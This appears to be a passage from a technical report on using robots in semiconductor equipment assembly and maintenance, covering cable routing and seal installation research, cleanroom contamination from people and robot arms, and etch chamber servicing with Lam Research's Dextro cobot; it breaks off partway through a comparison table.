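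An O-ring is a rubber ring that sits in a groove and forms a seal when another surface squeezes it. A ring 300 mm across is about 940 mm around. If a robot works round from one point and stretches the rubber by 1% as it goes, it will have about 9 mm left over at the end. Pressing the ring in at opposite points first, then halfway between them, spreads the surplus evenly. Twist is harder to detect, because a plain round ring looks the same after it has rolled over in its groove. A scratch from a gripper's edge can also let gas through. The job described in ASML's *EUV Assembler* listing includes testing modules for leaks. These tests should catch many of these faults, but only after someone has closed the joint.

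### How robots track a cable and plan its route

On the robot used by Tao and colleagues, one neural network estimates the depth of the scene from a pair of camera images, and another picks out the pixels that belong to the cable. Software turns those pixels into points in space and fits a chain of equal segments through them, to match the simulated cable. The policy receives only the four points just behind the gripper, plus the gripper's position and the arm's joint angles. It doesn't need the rest of the cable because that short stretch largely determines whether the cable enters the clip.

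The joints of the simulated cable are springy, and their resting angles drift towards their current angles, so a bent cable keeps some of its bend. This is a crude model of real materials, but it is fast enough for thousands of simulations to run at once. Tao and colleagues used reinforcement learning only for the difficult step, pushing an already grasped cable through one clip. They used conventional motion planning for grasping the cable and moving from clip to clip.

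On the real robot, software runs each command on a simulated copy of the arm and clips, then moves the real arm to the resulting joint angles. This method succeeded 15 times from 20 starting positions, many of them awkward, at a single clip. When the team sent commands straight to the arm, the best policy succeeded 10 times.

Planning the whole route is easier than tracking the cable, because a planner can ignore the exact curve and record only which clips and pegs the cable passes, in what order and on which side. *Efficient Spatial Representation and Routing of Deformable One-Dimensional Objects for Manipulation* (2022) describes an early example, in which the robot made one pick-and-place move, detected the cable's new shape and planned again, repeating these steps until the cable matched the goal.

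A robot can follow a cable by touch where a camera can't see it. *Cable Routing and Assembly using Tactile-driven Motion Primitives* (2023) divides routing and connecting a cable into sliding the robot's fingers along it without dropping it, pivoting it around pegs, threading it into slots and plugging in the USB connector at its end.

Planning how to install a seal mostly means choosing the order in which to press it into place. *Automating Deformable Gasket Assembly* (Adebola, Sadjadpour and colleagues, 2024) compared three scripted methods and one learned policy for pressing a flexible gasket into a narrow channel, with 100 trials in total. On a straight channel, the best script succeeded in all ten attempts, while the policy, trained on 250 demonstrations, succeeded in eight and was much slower. The difference in success could be chance, but the script is faster and needs no training,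 so it is the better starting point when a drawing already shows the groove. An O-ring would be a harder test than this straight strip because it has no free end where surplus rubber can go.

### Results on real robots

Tao and colleagues' robot guided a nylon rope through one clip in all 24 attempts, through two clips in 22 and through three in 18. Guiding it through three clips took 87 seconds. An earlier system, trained on thousands of demonstrations, needed about 200 seconds and succeeded in 12 of 24 attempts, but it did not have the exact clip positions that Tao and colleagues gave their robot. With three clips, their robot did as well with an Ethernet cable and a charger cable as with the rope, but it succeeded in 14 of 24 attempts with a thicker HDMI cable.

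*CaRoBio* (2025) describes a gripper with artificial fingernails that help it pick up a cable lying on a flat surface. The robot completed 31 of 35 routings with cables of medium and high stiffness. It had trouble when neighbouring slots pointed in very different directions, and the robot in the study by Tao and colleagues had the same problem.

In *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026), a robot moved and lined up the cable in 43 of 50 trials, and inserted it in 49 of 50 trials that started with the cable already aligned. It completed the whole job in 67 of 80 trials. Most of the failures therefore came from handling the cable. Many connector experiments leave out this step, including *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (2026), in which the robot starts with a car-door plug in its gripper.

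*Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot on a job close to real maintenance. At the American chipmaker Analog Devices, the robot had to unplug a fibre-optic cable, wipe its tip on a cleaning pad and plug it back in. The best of six set-ups scored 76% over 48 trials, but this score is the average of its success rates for grasping and inserting. The robot grasped the connector in 88% to 98% of trials, so it must have finished the whole job in only 54% to 65%. Each learned step had a one-minute time limit.

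| Study | Task | Trials | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Rope through one clip | 24 | 100% |
| | Rope through two clips | 24 | 92% |
| | Rope through three clips | 24 | 75% |
| | HDMI cable through three clips | 24 | 58% |
| *CaRoBio* | Medium and stiff cables through slots | 35 | 89% |
| *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* | Ribbon cable into connector housing | 80 | 84% |
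| He and colleagues | Unplug, clean and re-insert fibre connector | 48 | 54–65% |

He and his colleagues had also left the neighbouring ports empty, because their two-finger gripper was too clumsy to work among tightly packed cables. The policy was sensitive to irrelevant details, and failed when someone removed a red block from the background. A scanner cabin contains far more cables than this test did, and its appearance changes as people add parts.

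Tension makes cables much easier to handle. In *SymmGrid* (2026), a robot learned to put a rope into a bracket by practising on the real equipment, and in the fastest case reached 98% success in about 11 minutes. A small weight kept the rope taut and nearly straight. In toolmaking, a second gripper or a light spring could do the same by pulling on the far end of a cable.

Published tests with coolant hoses are scarcer. The *CaRoBio* gripper picked up hoses from a table but did not connect them. *First Cobotic-Assisted String Assembly of PIP-II SSR2 Cavities at Fermilab* (Parise, Aiazzi and Narug, 2026) describes a closer parallel. In a cleanroom at this American particle physics laboratory, a cobot helped join a prototype string of superconducting cavities, the metal chambers that accelerate particles. The job included aligning flanges and controlling the torque on connections to bellows,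 which are flexible corrugated metal tubes. This was real assembly work on expensive hardware, though the cobot assisted the team rather than replacing it.

### Comparing cables with pegs, nuts and belts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed four task boards that let laboratories test robots on the same assembly jobs. NIST hopes such tests will reduce false claims about what robots can do. The first board has pegs, gears, nuts and connectors, the second has belts and a chain, and the third has cables to route. The fourth requires the robot to lay out four wires of different lengths, press them into terminals, tie them into a bundle and remove the finished harness.

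| Operation | Competitions up to 2020 | Later evidence | Success on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid insertion | Fairly successful | Pegs with 0.02 mm clearance | 94% |
| Fastening | Number of fasteners rose from 4 to 18 | Nuts threaded in simulation | No comparable figure |
| Belts | Solved by many teams | Two-armed tests with partial credit | No comparable figure |
| Cable routing | Difficult for most teams | One clip; three clips | 100%; 75% |

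*Research Challenges and Progress in Robotic Grasping and Manipulation Competitions* (2021) reports the older results. Even then, the main difficulty with insertion was a connector that the robot had to insert, twist and lock. The few teams that could route wires used drawings to find the grooves and wiggled the wire in. The fastest team used a second robot to support the loose end. Belts were easier, probably because a belt has a fixed length and tension pulls it into shape.

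In *AlphaNIST*, Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to do the first board's 20 tasks, and it succeeded in 98.2% of attempts in simulation. They count a part as assembled once it is within 1 mm of its final position, so a success doesn't establish that a nut is tight. To their knowledge, no learned method had previously solved every task on any of the boards.

Google DeepMind used the second board to test its general-purpose models, but gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a robot earns 0.5 for putting a chain on one of two sprockets and 0.7 for putting it on both. A robot could therefore average 0.7 without ever finishing the task. The earlier *Gemini Robotics* (2025) scores belt tasks similarly.

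He and colleagues began with the fourth board, using conventional vision and force control to plug in a wire harness. Their system worked only if each connector already hung within 5 cm of its socket, with the cable within 45 degrees of vertical. The system was sensitive to lighting and needed a lot of recalibration and reprogramming even for a similar connector with a different number of contacts.

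Recent competitions have focused on cables. In 2026, Intrinsic, Google's industrial robotics business, held a contest to plug cables into electronic equipment, which it says attracted 5,000 developers. Teams trained their systems in simulation, and ten finalists then ran theirs remotely on a real robot, according to Intrinsic's *About the challenge*. A solo entrant, panav, scored 286 out of 300 points when the software had the exact positions of the parts, but found the real-world evaluation far harder (*Intrinsic AI Challenge*). Drawings of a chipmaking tool can give the intended position of every socket, but not the position of a dangling plug.

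*Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions* (2026) describes a European contest with a more varied board. Robots had ten minutes to find, insert, lever, wrap and press things on it. Together, these tasks resemble a technician's work more closely than a single insertion does, though teams earned points for each completed step.

### Reaching inside a tool

The robot had plenty of room in all these tests, but a technician may have to reach through a narrow opening, hold a part with one hand, turn a tool with the other, and check the back of the fitting with a mirror. If the mirror doesn't fit, the technician works by touch.

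A person's forearm fits through an access passage 120 mm wide and 200 mm deep, but a common two-finger gripper is about 150 mm wide when open. A slim robot arm 80 mm wide would have 40 mm to spare, so it could tilt by at most 40/200 radians, or 11 degrees. To reach a bolt that faces sideways, it would need another joint beyond the passage, where a person has a wrist and fingers.

The robot in *Industrial Cabling in Constrained Environments* (2024) could plug in two types of connector using specially shaped fingers, but the geometry of the workspace let it route the cable for only one of them.

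Ordinary industrial arms are stiff and precise but have bulky wrists, so they suit open modules on a bench, particularly if each cable goes in before the parts that would cover it. A second arm helps with almost any flexible part. Agile Robots, a German company, used two arms in a 2025 competition to guide both ends of a cable through fixtures at the same time. A camera then checked the position and alignment of the metal terminal at the cable's end, and a force sensor helped reduce friction as the arm pushed the terminal into the connector. This is the company's own account, but two arms were also fastest in the older NIST competitions.

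Snake-like arms have many short joints and can bend round obstacles. Engineers use them mostly to inspect enclosed machinery such as jet engines. Their weakness is that they flex under load. A rod's deflection rises with the cube of its length and falls with the fourth power of its diameter, so an arm of the same length but half as thick bends 16 times as far under the same load. A thin arm could carry a camera or a light plug through a narrow passage, but would struggle to push a tight hose onto its fitting unless it could brace itself against the tool's frame.

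A humanoid has two arms and roughly the same reach as the people the tools were designed for. This helps most with service work in a fab, where the machine is already closed and nobody can choose an easier assembly order. But a humanoid's head camera can't see inside a passage any better than a person can, so it would need capable hands with cameras near the fingertips. In new tools, docking connectors could eliminate some of the loose cables.

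### Robot hands and touch sensors

Most working robots still grip with two parallel fingers or suction cups. Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded iRobot, writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 kinds of parallel gripper, and that nobody has made jointed fingers strong, tough and long-lasting enough for real industrial use.

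Simple grippers can be made strong. The one that He and colleagues used can squeeze with more than 200 newtons, well above the highest force limit in the Facet-0 tests. Combining that strength with fine control in a small hand is harder. *ORBIT* (2026) describes a three-fingered hand that could not pick up a screw 3 mm in diameter until its fingers could move round the base of the hand. That movement let a rigid fingernail slide under the head of the screw. The hand also turned a cube by 90 degrees in under a second and unscrewed a jar lid. These were proof-of-concept demonstrations, so they don't show how often the hand would fail or how long it would last.

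Robot hands may last longer in toolmaking than in other industries because they would grasp things less often. If a hand wore out after 100,000 grasps, it would last about 17 days when grasping something every ten seconds for 16 hours a day, or 5,760 times a day. At 500 grasps a day, which is more plausible for slow assembly work, it would last 200 days. A failure inside an expensive machine would still be costly, so the factory would need to replace hands well before they wore out.

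Touch sensors are improving too. Process Online's *Winner of Propel-AIR robotics and AI sprint announced* (2026) reports that Contactile, an Australian company that makes sensors to measure force, slip and friction, won an industry development prize in August 2026. Measuring slip is particularly useful for cables, because a robot that follows a cable by touch has to let it slide without dropping it. The prize is a sign of commercial interest, but it doesn't prove that the sensors survive factory work. Human hands set a high standard. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of each hand, including about 1,000 at each fingertip.

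### Can robots learn dexterity from video?

Figure and Tesla have trained humanoids on video of people using their hands. Brooks argues that this cannot produce human-like dexterity, because video does not record touch. He calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Fortune*, 2026).

Brooks bases this on how machine learning succeeded in other fields. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from huge datasets, but engineers first put the data into a form that kept what mattered to people. For speech, they could draw on decades of telephone engineering, which had established how much of a sound listeners need. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing, because he thinks people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, while a policy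 reacts directly to each new sensation.

Brooks's most vivid evidence is an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Brooks concludes that robots need much better touch sensing. But she still lit the match, using her eyes and the sense of force in her muscles, which are roughly what a robot with a camera and a wrist sensor has. A scanner factory could let many jobs take four times as long, but it could not allow fumbling near a polished surface.

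Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company builds wheeled warehouse robots and he complains that investors ask why it doesn't build humanoids. His point about missing data is still sound, but video may be more useful than he allows. Recordings of human behaviour greatly improved the results of Figure's home trials, though housework requires little fine touch.

The best reply to Brooks is that robots can learn contact skills without recordings of human touch. Ma and colleagues' policy learned from simulated forces and still worked on real connectors. Without human demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues' simulated robot learned to put a part down and grasp it again, turn a connector by pressing it against the board, and leave one part half-finished while it assembled another. Although nobody programmed a plan, this behaviour looks much like the planning Brooks thinks ordinary policies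 lack.

Engineers at Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, argue more broadly in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that general-purpose learning works for robots as it does for images and language, given enough data. That argument alone doesn't resolve the objection about touch, since more video would still lack touch data, and π0.5 did poorly at tight insertion.

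Brooks is therefore probably right that video alone won't teach a robot to seat an O-ring, but the robot could learn by practicing. It could seat the same ring hundreds of times in a cheap copy of the groove, recording the forces at its fingertips and testing each joint for leaks. The leak test would supply the reward, so nobody would need to record what a technician feels.

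## Robots and people as sources of contamination

Whoever works on a chipmaking tool has to keep it clean as well as assemble it correctly, because an O-ring that passes its leak test can still carry grease into a vacuum. People shed skin, fibres and grease. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*, Christian Felkel of the German robot maker KUKA sees a clear benefit in using robots where the risk of contamination is high. The benefit depends on the robot, because an ordinary arm can shed more dust than a person in a cleanroom suit.

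### Particles, films and residues

Particles are solid specks, such as skin flakes or metal worn off a screw thread. A speck 0.5 micrometres (µm) across is 50 times as wide as the 10-nanometre lines that ASML's High-NA laboratory printed, so on a wafer it can block an etch or break a wire. On the reticle it can spoil the same spot in every exposure, on a mirror it scatters light, and in a seal it can open a leak. *Controlling Particulates and Dust in Vacuum Systems* (2020) identifies people and friction as the sources of particles during assembly, and states that specks larger than about a micrometre eventually settle on surfaces, while smaller ones stay in the air.

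Molecular films form when vapours from plastics, lubricants or glue stick to a surface. Traces of ammonia can spoil photoresist on a wafer. Carbon is the main contaminant on EUV mirrors, and each nanometre of it reduces a mirror's reflectivity by about 1%, according to *Characterization of carbon contamination under ion and hot atom bombardment* (2014). With 1 nanometre on each of six mirrors, the wafer would receive about 6% less light.

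Handling residues, left by the touch of a hand, glove or gripper, can release both particles and vapour. Engineers at the European Southern Observatory tested carefully cleaned camera parts for *Outgassing of CCD Components in the Vacuum*. Most gave off little or nothing, but finger grease, glue, painted shields and a rubber O-ring gave off more. Gloves only partly solve the problem because, according to the trade magazine *Spectroscopy*, they can transfer as much contamination as bare fingers or more.

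### Cleanroom classes

The international standard ISO 14644-1 grades air by the number of particles in it. For class N, the limit on particles of size D or larger, with D in micrometres, is

C = 10^N × (0.1/D)^2.08 per cubic metre

For class 5 and particles of 0.5 µm, this gives

10^5 × (0.1/0.5)^2.08 ≈ 3,520

Each class allows a tenth as many particles as the next one up, so the limit for such particles is 352 in class 4 and 35 in class 3. The formula holds for particle sizes from 0.1 to 5 µm, according to *Scattered light noise due to dust particles contamination in the vacuum pipes* (2025), which applies it to dust in a gravitational-wave detector.

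If the air in a room mixes well, the particle concentration equals the number of particles shed per second divided by the volume of filtered air supplied per second. A room that receives 1 cubic metre of filtered air per second stays within class 5 as long as the people and machines in it together shed fewer than 3,520 particles per second.

### How much people and robots shed

Whyte, Whyte and colleagues (2014) used this relationship in reverse in *Calculation of air supply rates for non-unidirectional airflow cleanrooms*. They counted particles while two people in full cleanroom suits did their normal work at a drug company, then multiplied the count by the effective air supply to get 908 particles of 0.5 µm or more per second. The paper lists this as the rate for one person, but its measurements give 908 for both workers together, so each probably shed about 450.

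Clothing and movement greatly affect how many particles a person sheds. Romano, Milani and Joppolo (2020), in *Airborne particle and microbiological human emission rate investigation for cleanroom clothing combinations*, put one man in a small chamber of filtered air and had him repeat set movements in seven outfits. Standing still, he shed between 47 and 595 particles a second. Bending his knees raised this to between 168 and 5,036. He shed the least in a disposable suit over long polyester underclothes. During knee bends, he shed the most in a reusable suit over cotton. Service technicians crouch and reach a lot, so the figures for standing still probably understate how much they shed.

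Whyte and colleagues cite a 1995 book that gives the emissions of a six-jointed robot arm before and after its makers modified it for cleanrooms.

| Source | Particles of 0.5 µm or more per second | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Person in indoor clothes, exercising | 35,500 | Whyte and colleagues |
| Person in a suit of loosely woven fabric, exercising | 17,000 | Whyte and colleagues |
| Person in a suit of tighter fabric, exercising | 2,170 | Whyte and colleagues |
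| Same kind of suit, normal work | About 450 (corrected) | Whyte and colleagues |
| Best disposable suit, bending knees | 168 | Romano and colleagues |
| Ordinary robot arm | 4,000 | Whyte and colleagues |
| Modified robot arm | 0.3 | Whyte and colleagues |

On these figures, the ordinary arm shed about nine times as much as a person at work, and the modified arm about 1,500 times less. In the room with 1 cubic metre of air per second, the ordinary arm would exceed the class 5 limit on its own. With one worker instead, the room would meet class 5 but not class 4, and with only the modified arm it would easily meet class 3. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because the robot figures are three decades old and come from one example.

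If a technician has to stand beside a cobot to supervise it, the robot's particles add to the technician's 450 a second, and the advantage of using a clean robot disappears. To keep that advantage, a factory has to let the robot work alone or have people supervise it from outside the room.

Cleanroom air usually flows from ceiling to floor, so it can carry dust from a robot arm, or from a person leaning over, straight into an open module below. *Clean Machines*, from a robotics trade association, notes that an arm mounted above a wafer has to meet a much higher cleanliness standard.

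### Where a robot's dust comes from

*Equipment Certification* (2026), by Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute that tests equipment for cleanrooms, identifies wear from rubbing as the main cause of particle emission. Gears and bearings wear inside a robot's joints, and seals wear against the moving shafts. Belts shed rubber, and cables rub against each other whenever the arm bends. Lubricants can leak or evaporate. Fans that cool the motors and electronics blow out dust that has settled inside.

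Coatings are a less obvious source. Fraunhofer IPA (2025) tested a KUKA KR 6 arm and found its emissions low enough for class 5, but the coating was flaking off, probably because someone had tightened screws through it. Installation can therefore make a clean robot a source of contamination.

Makers of cleanroom arms use smooth, tough coatings, better seals and enclosed cables. Some also draw air out of the arm through a hose so dust from the joints doesn't reach the room. This works only while the casing is intact, because a crack lets the dust escape.

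Like a person, a robot arm with clean joints still makes particles when it slides a pin into a hole or drives a screw. The spiral search described earlier might scrape a pin across 32 mm of metal before it finds the hole. A technician who finds the hole by feel in one or two touches would probably make fewer particles, so a long search could offset some of the advantage of the robot's clean joints.

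### How a robot gets a cleanroom rating

*Cleanliness Analysis of Robotic Arm and End-Effectors* (Kreck, 2016) describes how Fraunhofer IPA tests how many particles a robot emits. Staff clean the robot and put it in a class 1 cleanroom, where almost any particle they detect must come from the robot. They run it and find the spots that emit the most particles. They then count particles at those spots for longer and calculate how likely the counts are to exceed the limit for each cleanroom class.

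In Kreck's example, the counter at the worst of four spots measured an average of 51.7 particles of 0.2 µm or more per cubic foot (28 litres) of air, below the class 4 limit of 67. Two of the other spots met class 1, but one dirty joint can spoil a part, so the overall rating has to be based on the worst spot. Kreck also insists on calling the robot "suitable for" class 4 rather than a class 4 robot, because the classes describe air.

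Running a robot more slowly can improve its cleanliness rating. Fraunhofer IPA (2024) found a KUKA cobot, the LBR iisy 11 CR, suitable for class 2 at 40% of its top speed and class 3 at 80%. Fraunhofer IPA (2023) found a KUKA KR 10 carrying 10 kg suitable for class 5 at half speed but only class 6 at full speed. Scanner assembly is slow, so a factory could run its robots slowly to keep them cleaner without losing much time.

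Size may be a bigger obstacle. The KR 20 R1810 CR, a cleanroom arm that can lift 20 kg, was suitable only for class 6 when Fraunhofer IPA (2025) tested it at 80% speed. Class 6 allows a thousand times as many particles as class 3. Heavy modules might therefore need a hoist for cleanliness as well as for good force sensing. Moving between tools is less of a problem, because KUKA sells the small cobot on a wheeled base also rated for class 3 (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

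A rating applies to the robot as tested. Fraunhofer IPA warns that oil leaks, ageing and transport damage can change the result, and a new gripper or an extra cable could too. For robots that carry wafers, *Robotics for Electronics Manufacturing* describes a more direct measure, the number of particles each wafer picks up per pass. A toolmaker could adapt this by leaving a clean test wafer in a module while the robot works, then counting the particles that landed on it.

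### Stricter limits for vacuum and EUV optics

Clean air does not guarantee a clean vacuum, because outgassing, the slow release of gas from a material, can coat a mirror without adding particles to the air. According to *Ultra-clean vacuum, the right level at the right location* (2022), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, gas at a pressure of 10⁻⁶ millibars, about a billionth of an atmosphere, can deposit one layer of molecules on a surface every second. At 10⁻⁹ millibars, a layer takes about 17 minutes if every molecule sticks.

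An EUV scanner runs at a much higher pressure, but nearly all the gas is hydrogen. *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (2021) explains that about 5 pascals (0.05 millibars) of hydrogen keeps the mirrors clean, because the EUV light turns some of it into a reactive plasma. Hydrogen converts carbon into methane, which the pumps remove. Scanners also have a separate hydrogen cleaner that strips about 1 nanometre of carbon a minute, according to *Miniature Plasma Source for In-Situ Scanner Cleaning* (2021). Silicones, however, can leave silicon compounds that hydrogen does not readily clear.

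Engineers normally clean a vacuum system by baking it, which drives water and other vapours out of the metal. An EUV machine cannot be baked after installation, so its parts have to be clean when they go in (Huijser, van Putten and van der Lans, 2019, *Creating a Controlled Gas Environment for Lifetime Testing of EUV Optics*). According to Bergner and Flämmich's *20 years of supplying high-purity vacuum components to ASML*, thousands of precision parts must work in this vacuum, so each can contribute only a small share of the total outgassing.

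The total follows from the pumps:

allowed outgassing = allowed pressure × pumping speed

If designers allow a hydrocarbon pressure of 10⁻⁹ millibars and the pumps remove 1,000 litres a second, all the parts together may release at most 10⁻⁶ millibar-litres of hydrocarbons per second. If each square centimetre of a plastic releases 10⁻⁸ millibar-litres per second, 100 square centimetres of it, less than the area of a postcard, would use up the allowance. These numbers are only illustrative, and engineers set separate limits for water, hydrocarbons and other substances. ASML has applied such limits even to the photoresists on wafers. Laboratories had to test them against its outgassing specification before using them on an early EUV scanner (Pollentier, Lokasani and Gronheid, 2012).

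A robot that assembles or repairs a scanner leaves before the pumps start, so it does not have to meet the limits for parts that stay inside. Its vapours matter only while it works near open optics, but the residues it leaves behind matter for much longer. Fraunhofer IPA (2024) measured ammonia emissions from the same KUKA cobot at less than 7 billionths of a gram per second. That is reassuring for photoresist, but the robot was at rest at 23 °C, and the ammonia measurement does not cover hydrocarbons from warm grease or residue the gripper leaves on a part.

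### Humanoids and soft hands

Humanoids have more joints than a single robot arm, and most also have cooling fans and soft coverings. In May, Fraunhofer IPA (2026) announced the first full results of a humanoid benchmark that includes particle emission, outgassing and ease of cleaning. It tested a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid with three-fingered hands. The institute concluded that the robot "could be suitable" for class 5 cleanrooms, so a humanoid can probably be about as clean as a person in a good suit, at least when new. But class 5 allows 100 times as many particles as class 3, and the announcement doesn't include an outgassing result.

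Evidence from factories is not yet available. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, will start testing the humanoid robot Atlas in its fabs in early 2027, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026). Its four-legged Spot robots have completed more than 90,000 inspections in Singapore since April, but these were in the sub-fab, which houses pumps and other support equipment and has much looser cleanliness requirements.

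A robot's soft hands are harder to make compatible with EUV optics than the rest of its body. Fingertip sensors that photograph a deforming surface usually rely on a silicone gel, which is a poor material to press against a part that will go into a scanner's vacuum. Other soft plastics have a related problem. Engineers generally avoid polymers in high vacuum because baking reduces their outgassing much less than it reduces that of metals, according to *Outgassing rates of PEEK, Kapton® and Vespel® polymers* (Sammartano, 2020). A cleanroom glove would keep the gel off the part, but it would dull the hand's sense of touch and could leave residues of its own.

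For rigid parts, a robot can avoid the trade-off between touch and cleanliness by using bare metal fingertips and a force sensor in the wrist, as long as the metal does not scratch the part. It could change fingertips between greasy and clean jobs, and technicians could bake the used ones. Cables and O-rings benefit more from soft fingers, so the trade-off remains for them.

### Which is cleaner for each job?

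A small cleanroom arm working alone is the cleaner choice for assembling light, rigid parts. People may still be the cleaner choice for heavy parts, unless a hoist lets the factory use a small arm. Unpacking also needs care because, as Taborelli explains in *Cleaning and surface properties*, packaging and storage can contaminate a part after cleaning.

Robots have only a slight advantage over people in keeping optics clean during alignment. *Demystifying dust contamination in quantum optics labs* (2024) measured dust around optical tables and found that the people working there had a negligible effect on it. A filter unit above the table kept the air at class 1 to 2, and a lab coat and hood cut the dust from a person about tenfold. Good airflow therefore matters more than whether a person or a robot makes the adjustment. A small motor on the mount would be better than either, since nothing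 would have to reach over the mirror.

In chamber cleaning, the deposits inside the chamber release far more particles than a technician or a robot does, so the choice between the two should depend on which removes the deposits more thoroughly.

Whether a robot or a person is cleaner at replacing parts depends on the job. A wheeled cobot rated for class 3 could be cleaner than a technician at simple exchanges in the open parts of a tool. But a travelling robot picks up dirt on its wheels and casing, and someone has to wipe it down before each job. In one of Kreck's examples, cleaning a surface removed 97% of particles of 5 µm or more but still left over 1,100 per square centimetre. Near EUV optics, trained people with clean gloves remain the safer choice until someone tests what contamination robot hands leave behind.

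## Robots that clean chambers and replace parts in chip factories

Robots in production fabs already handle a few steps in the middle of the long procedure for cleaning etch chambers. Judging how much they help requires knowing the other steps and how long a chamber sits idle while nobody is working on it.

### Plasma cleans and wet cleans

A dielectric etcher cuts holes and trenches in insulating films, typically with gases made of carbon and fluorine. Some fragments of these gases stick to the chamber walls and build up into a tough polymer that can flake off onto the wafers.

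The tool can remove much of this polymer without being opened. In a plasma clean, it pumps out the etching gas, lets in oxygen and switches on the plasma. The oxygen turns the polymer's carbon into carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide, which the pumps remove.

But the plasma barely reaches some surfaces, such as the gaps behind rings, and some residues, including aluminium fluoride, don't turn into a gas at the chamber's temperature. Plasma also wears away the parts it touches, and cleaning can't restore them. Technicians eventually have to open the chamber for a wet clean, so called because they wipe it with water or alcohol. They usually replace the worn parts at the same time.

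### A manual service of an etch chamber

The order of steps is much the same from tool to tool, though the details differ. Technicians take the chamber out of production, often run a last plasma clean, switch off the heaters and wait for the chamber to cool. A lid at 120 °C in a 22 °C room would take about 1.7 hours to cool to 40 °C if the temperature difference shrank by 63% every hour.

A robot with a metal gripper could handle hotter parts than a gloved person can, but the parts might not fit together. An aluminium seat 300 mm across expands by about 0.55 mm when it is 80 °C warmer than the new ring, so a ring with 0.05 mm of clearance would not go over it.

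While the chamber cools, the tool purges it of toxic and corrosive gas by repeatedly filling it with nitrogen and pumping it out. If each cycle fills the chamber to 100 millibars and pumps it down to 0.1, one cycle leaves a thousandth of the old gas and three leave a billionth. This calculation covers only free gas, and deposits on the walls can keep releasing fumes after the chamber is opened. Oitzman (2024), in *Lam Research’s Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency*, reports that people who remove wall polymer by hand need heavy protective breathing equipment.

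The technicians then fill the chamber with nitrogen to atmospheric pressure and open the lid. Moisture from the room starts to settle on the walls, and the pumps have to remove it later.

Technicians then remove the worn parts, which may include the edge ring that surrounds the wafer, the liners that shield the walls, and the plate through which gas enters. Many of these parts are silicon, quartz or ceramic, so they chip easily, and deposits can make them stick. Technicians bag them on the spot to stop flakes from spreading through the cleanroom.

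Cleaning the chamber walls involves wiping them with damp lint-free cloths, turning to a fresh face of the cloth after each pass, and scraping where the polymer is thick. The walls often have a ceramic coating, which a careless scrape can damage, creating a new source of particles.

New parts must be positioned correctly as well as fit. In an etcher, ions travel down to the wafer through a thin electrified layer at the bottom of the plasma. If the edge ring around the wafer is too high or too low, this layer bends near the wafer's rim and the ions arrive at an angle. A tilt of 0.1 degrees shifts the bottom of a hole 5 micrometres deep sideways by about 9 nanometres, which is a serious error in an advanced chip.

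After fitting fresh O-rings, technicians close the joints and tighten the bolts in stages, working back and forth across each joint to compress the seal evenly. The bolts also affect temperature, because a vacuum has very little gas to carry heat across a gap, so heat passes mainly where two surfaces press firmly together. One loose bolt can leave part of the chamber too hot or too cold even when the joint doesn't leak.

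Procedures also drift because people make small changes of their own from one shift to the next, according to *Lam Research Introduces Dextro* (Price, 2024). This is a problem for fabs, which try to keep every chamber of the same type working identically.

### Requalifying the chamber

Closing the lid starts a long series of checks, called requalification. The pumps remove most of the air within minutes, but water leaves the walls slowly. While it does, pressure falls roughly in inverse proportion to time. A chamber that reaches 10⁻⁵ millibars after one hour would need about ten hours to reach 10⁻⁶, unless heat or a purge drives the water out faster. Leaving the chamber open for less time can shorten the wait.

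To test for leaks, the tool closes the valve to the pumps and measures how fast the pressure rises:

leak rate = volume × pressure rise / time

If the pressure in a 50-litre chamber rises by 0.001 millibars in a minute, gas is entering at about 0.0008 millibar-litres per second. Some of that gas may come from damp walls. A leak raises the pressure at a steady rate, while the flow of gas from the walls slows over time. If the rate is too high, a technician can spray helium around each joint and check for it with a detector connected to the chamber.

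The tool then passes a blank wafer through the chamber, and an inspection machine counts the particles on it before and after. Fabs generally need several good results, because one wafer is weak evidence. If it picks up two particles, the true average could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per wafer.

Bare walls also absorb more of some reactive gases than coated ones, which changes the etching speed. The tool therefore runs dummy wafers until a thin, stable coating has formed. It then etches test wafers, and another machine measures how much film was removed at many points on each one. If the average and the variation are within limits, the chamber can return to production.

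Most of this work is already automatic. The tool runs the pumps and moves the wafers, and people mainly start each test and diagnose failures, so better robot hands would do little to speed it up.

A full service often takes most of a day. Suppose it takes 12 hours, with four hours of hand work and eight of cooling, pumping and testing. A robot that did all the hand work two to four times faster would save two to three hours, or 17% to 25% of the total. Avoiding mistakes can save almost as much time as speeding up one step. If 5% of services fail a test and each failure adds 12 hours, the average loss is 0.6 hours per service.

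### Dextro

In December 2024, Lam Research introduced Dextro, which it describes as the industry's first collaborative robot for maintaining wafer-processing tools. A mobile cart carries the robot arm and its control system. A technician guides the cart to a tool, docks it and operates the robot remotely. The arm is a UR5e from Universal Robots, with a reach of 850 mm and a payload of 5 kg. Its quick-change wrist lets it use a different attachment for each task.

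Docking puts the cart in a known position against the tool, so the arm can probably return to taught positions and avoid much of the accuracy problem mobile robots normally have.

At its launch, Dextro served Lam's Flex G and H series of dielectric etchers. According to Oitzman, the robot installs consumable parts and presses them into place, tightens high-precision bolts that seal the vacuum, and removes polymer from the side walls without anyone taking the lower chamber apart. The table compares these tasks with manual service.

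| Step | Who or what normally does it | Dextro at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cool, purge and vent | The tool, started by a technician | No |
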